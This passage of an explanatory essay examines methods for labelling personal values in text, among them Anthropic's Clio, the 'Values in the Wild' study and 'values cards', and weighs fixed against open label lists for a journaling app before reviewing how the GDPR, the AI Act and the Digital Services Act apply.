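In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the original topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. It also found uses that few designers would have put on a list, such as interpreting dreams. But the test covered only topics, which are easier to identify than values because two people can write about the same job for different reasons.

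Clio also discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts, because a description of a rare concern could identify someone. This sensibly protects privacy in a report about millions of people, but in a journaling app it would recreate the problem of off-list values, since a concern shared by only a few users would never become a category. An app could avoid this by building categories from one person's diary and showing them only to that person, though a new user would have too few entries for this to work well.

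Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, used Clio's methods to look for values. They started with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgment more than facts. A Claude model then named the values in each conversation in a few words of its own. It found 3,307 values in Claude's replies and 2,483 in what people wrote, counting people's values only when they stated them explicitly.

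These numbers are far higher than Schwartz's 19, and some of the extra categories cover values Schwartz left out. For instance, one group of values in Claude's replies concerns spiritual fulfilment. Huang and colleagues also think every value on Schwartz's and Rokeach's lists has an equivalent among theirs, so the older lists were incomplete rather than wrong.

But some of the 2,483 labels overlap a good deal, such as "clarity", "clear communication", "directness" and "simplicity", which are all among the ten most common human values. The same label can also cover different things. The most common human value, "authenticity", came up most in writing marketing material, fiction and job applications or career plans. Someone who wants an advertisement to sound authentic may not care much about being true to themselves.

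Human reviewers judged that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time. This is reassuring, but approving a plausible label is easier than coming up with the same one independently. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude was labelling its own conversations and may be inclined to see helpfulness in them. "Helpfulness" was the most common value in Claude's replies, at 23%, which could reflect this bias or Claude's training to be helpful.

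### Recording what a person attends to

All of these methods still reduce a value to a word or two. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) instead records what a person pays attention to when making a choice. It builds on Charles Taylor's idea that people use values to judge their options as better or worse, and it excludes merely practical considerations. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second consideration reflects a value.

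A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviews the person. If they offer a slogan or a rule, it asks what good thing the rule protects, when they last lived by it, or whom they admire for it. It also asks what they or that person paid attention to. It then writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, which the person can edit until it seems right. The paper shows how "honesty" can become three different cards: one about stating how strong the evidence is, one about making sure the listener understands, and one about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

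A card for the person who turned down the promotion might list "moments when my father tells me something new" and "silences that neither of us needs to fill". A card for another writer with the same Sunday routine might list "signs that he is coping on his own", but a tool with a fixed list would label both cards "caring".

Klingefjord and colleagues tested the method with 500 Americans, chosen to match the country's mix of ages, sexes and political affiliations. Each participant considered how a chatbot should answer a difficult message, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The process usually took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. After the researchers merged duplicates, 85 values remained. About 89% of participants felt well represented.

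That last figure is hard to interpret because people readily accept flattering descriptions, and nobody received a one-word label for comparison. It is somewhat more convincing because participants could edit the card. They were also advising a chatbot on how to treat someone else, which may bring out different values than writing in a private diary would. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results.

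The method may also influence people more than a single word does. In Wilson's experiments, explaining a preference could temporarily change it, and writing a card requires that kind of explanation. The card then gives the writer a list of things to notice. An accurate list may help them enjoy Sunday evenings more, but a detailed card based on a model's misreading of them could misdirect their attention more effectively than the word "caring" would.

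### The case for keeping a list

Anyone can read a fixed list, see that spirituality is missing and object. Labels that a model writes itself are harder to criticize because there is no list of the words it tends to avoid. For example, it might describe evenings with a parent as "family duty" for one writer and "quality time" for another. Each phrase looks reasonable by itself, so someone would have to compare thousands of entries to see if the model tended to use one for women and the other for men.

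Researchers also used fixed lists to find most of the biases described earlier. Chetvergov and colleagues could count the models' mistakes because every text had a correct answer from the same ten values. Shahid and colleagues detected the shift in GPT-4's freely worded rewrites only by sorting both versions into Schwartz's categories.

A fixed list also makes it easier to compare entries over time. A writer whose open labels change from "rest" in March to "self-care" in October can't tell whether their life has changed or only the model's wording. A chart with fixed categories can also mislead them, particularly if the company switches models, but the company can check for this by having both models label the same entries.

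An app could combine the two approaches by showing writers open descriptions that they can edit, while the company uses a fixed list to check a sample of those descriptions for bias. The company would then be putting the list to its best use without using its labels to tell writers who they are. The arrangement would fail if the company also used the labels to choose prompts, because what people write about would again depend on the list.

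### What EU data protection law covers

Several European Union laws affect these designs, although none was written for value labels. The most relevant is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 9 prohibits organizations from processing personal data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. For a journaling app, the obvious exception is the writer's explicit consent.

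The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "reveal" broadly:

- In 2022, it considered a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online (case C-184/20). It held that Article 9 covers a partner's name if the name indirectly discloses someone's sexual orientation.
- In 2023, it held in a case about Meta that visits to certain websites can reveal sensitive information (C-252/21). Article 9 applies whether or not that information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it.
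- In 2024, it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though the customer might be buying them for someone else (C-21/23).

Under this reasoning, a label such as "religious faith" would probably fall under Article 9 even if the model had misread the entry. "Achievement" probably wouldn't, and "equality" is less clear because the GDPR doesn't define a philosophical belief. A company can't avoid the question by leaving religion off its list. If a diary describes going to church, the software processes information about the writer's religion before attaching any label.

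The GDPR also gives people a right to see the data a company holds about them. In 2017, the EU Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data (C-434/16), which suggests that a model's judgments about a writer are the writer's personal data too. Users could therefore request labels that an app never displays. They also have a right to correct inaccurate data, but it is much harder to prove that a label such as "values security" is wrong than to prove that a date of birth is.

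### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

The EU's AI Act regulates emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Software that analyses only the words of a diary falls outside this definition. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices, which aren't binding, confirm that analysing the content of written text doesn't count as emotion recognition, but analysing how someone types does. A spoken diary could therefore fall under the rules if the software analyses tone of voice.

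The Act bans emotion recognition systems that meet the definition from workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The commentary in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that organizations using such a system elsewhere must tell the people exposed to it. Neither rule covers an employer's well-being app that infers stress from typed entries, though the GDPR still applies. This is odd because a written entry can reveal far more about a person's feelings than a frown can.

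The Act separately bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the techniques substantially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Another ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, with similar conditions on distorted behaviour and harm. An app that gradually asks more about family would rarely meet these tests. It might if it deceived users about their own answers and they made seriously damaging decisions as a result.

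The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, the amendments rolled back nothing already in force, so the bans on manipulation and on emotion recognition at work and school, which have applied since February 2025, remain. The amendments delayed duties for many high-risk systems, a category that includes permitted emotion recognition, by 16 months to December 2027. They also added bans on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). These new bans don't affect value labels.

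The July regulation didn't amend the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the regulation was one part of a package the Commission published in November 2025. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate part of that package.

The Digital Services Act regulates recommender systems on online platforms, which it defines as services that store information provided by users and spread it to the public. Platforms must explain in their terms the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options for changing them, although small companies are exempt. A social network that ranked posts mainly by value labels would have to disclose this. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. Someone who switches to that version may still follow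 accounts they discovered through the profiled feed, as the experiment on X found.

These recommender rules don't cover the prompts a private journaling app chooses, because the app doesn't spread anything to the public. A platform has to explain why it shows a user a stranger's photographs, but that Act places no equivalent duty on a journaling app that repeatedly prompts a user to write about their father.
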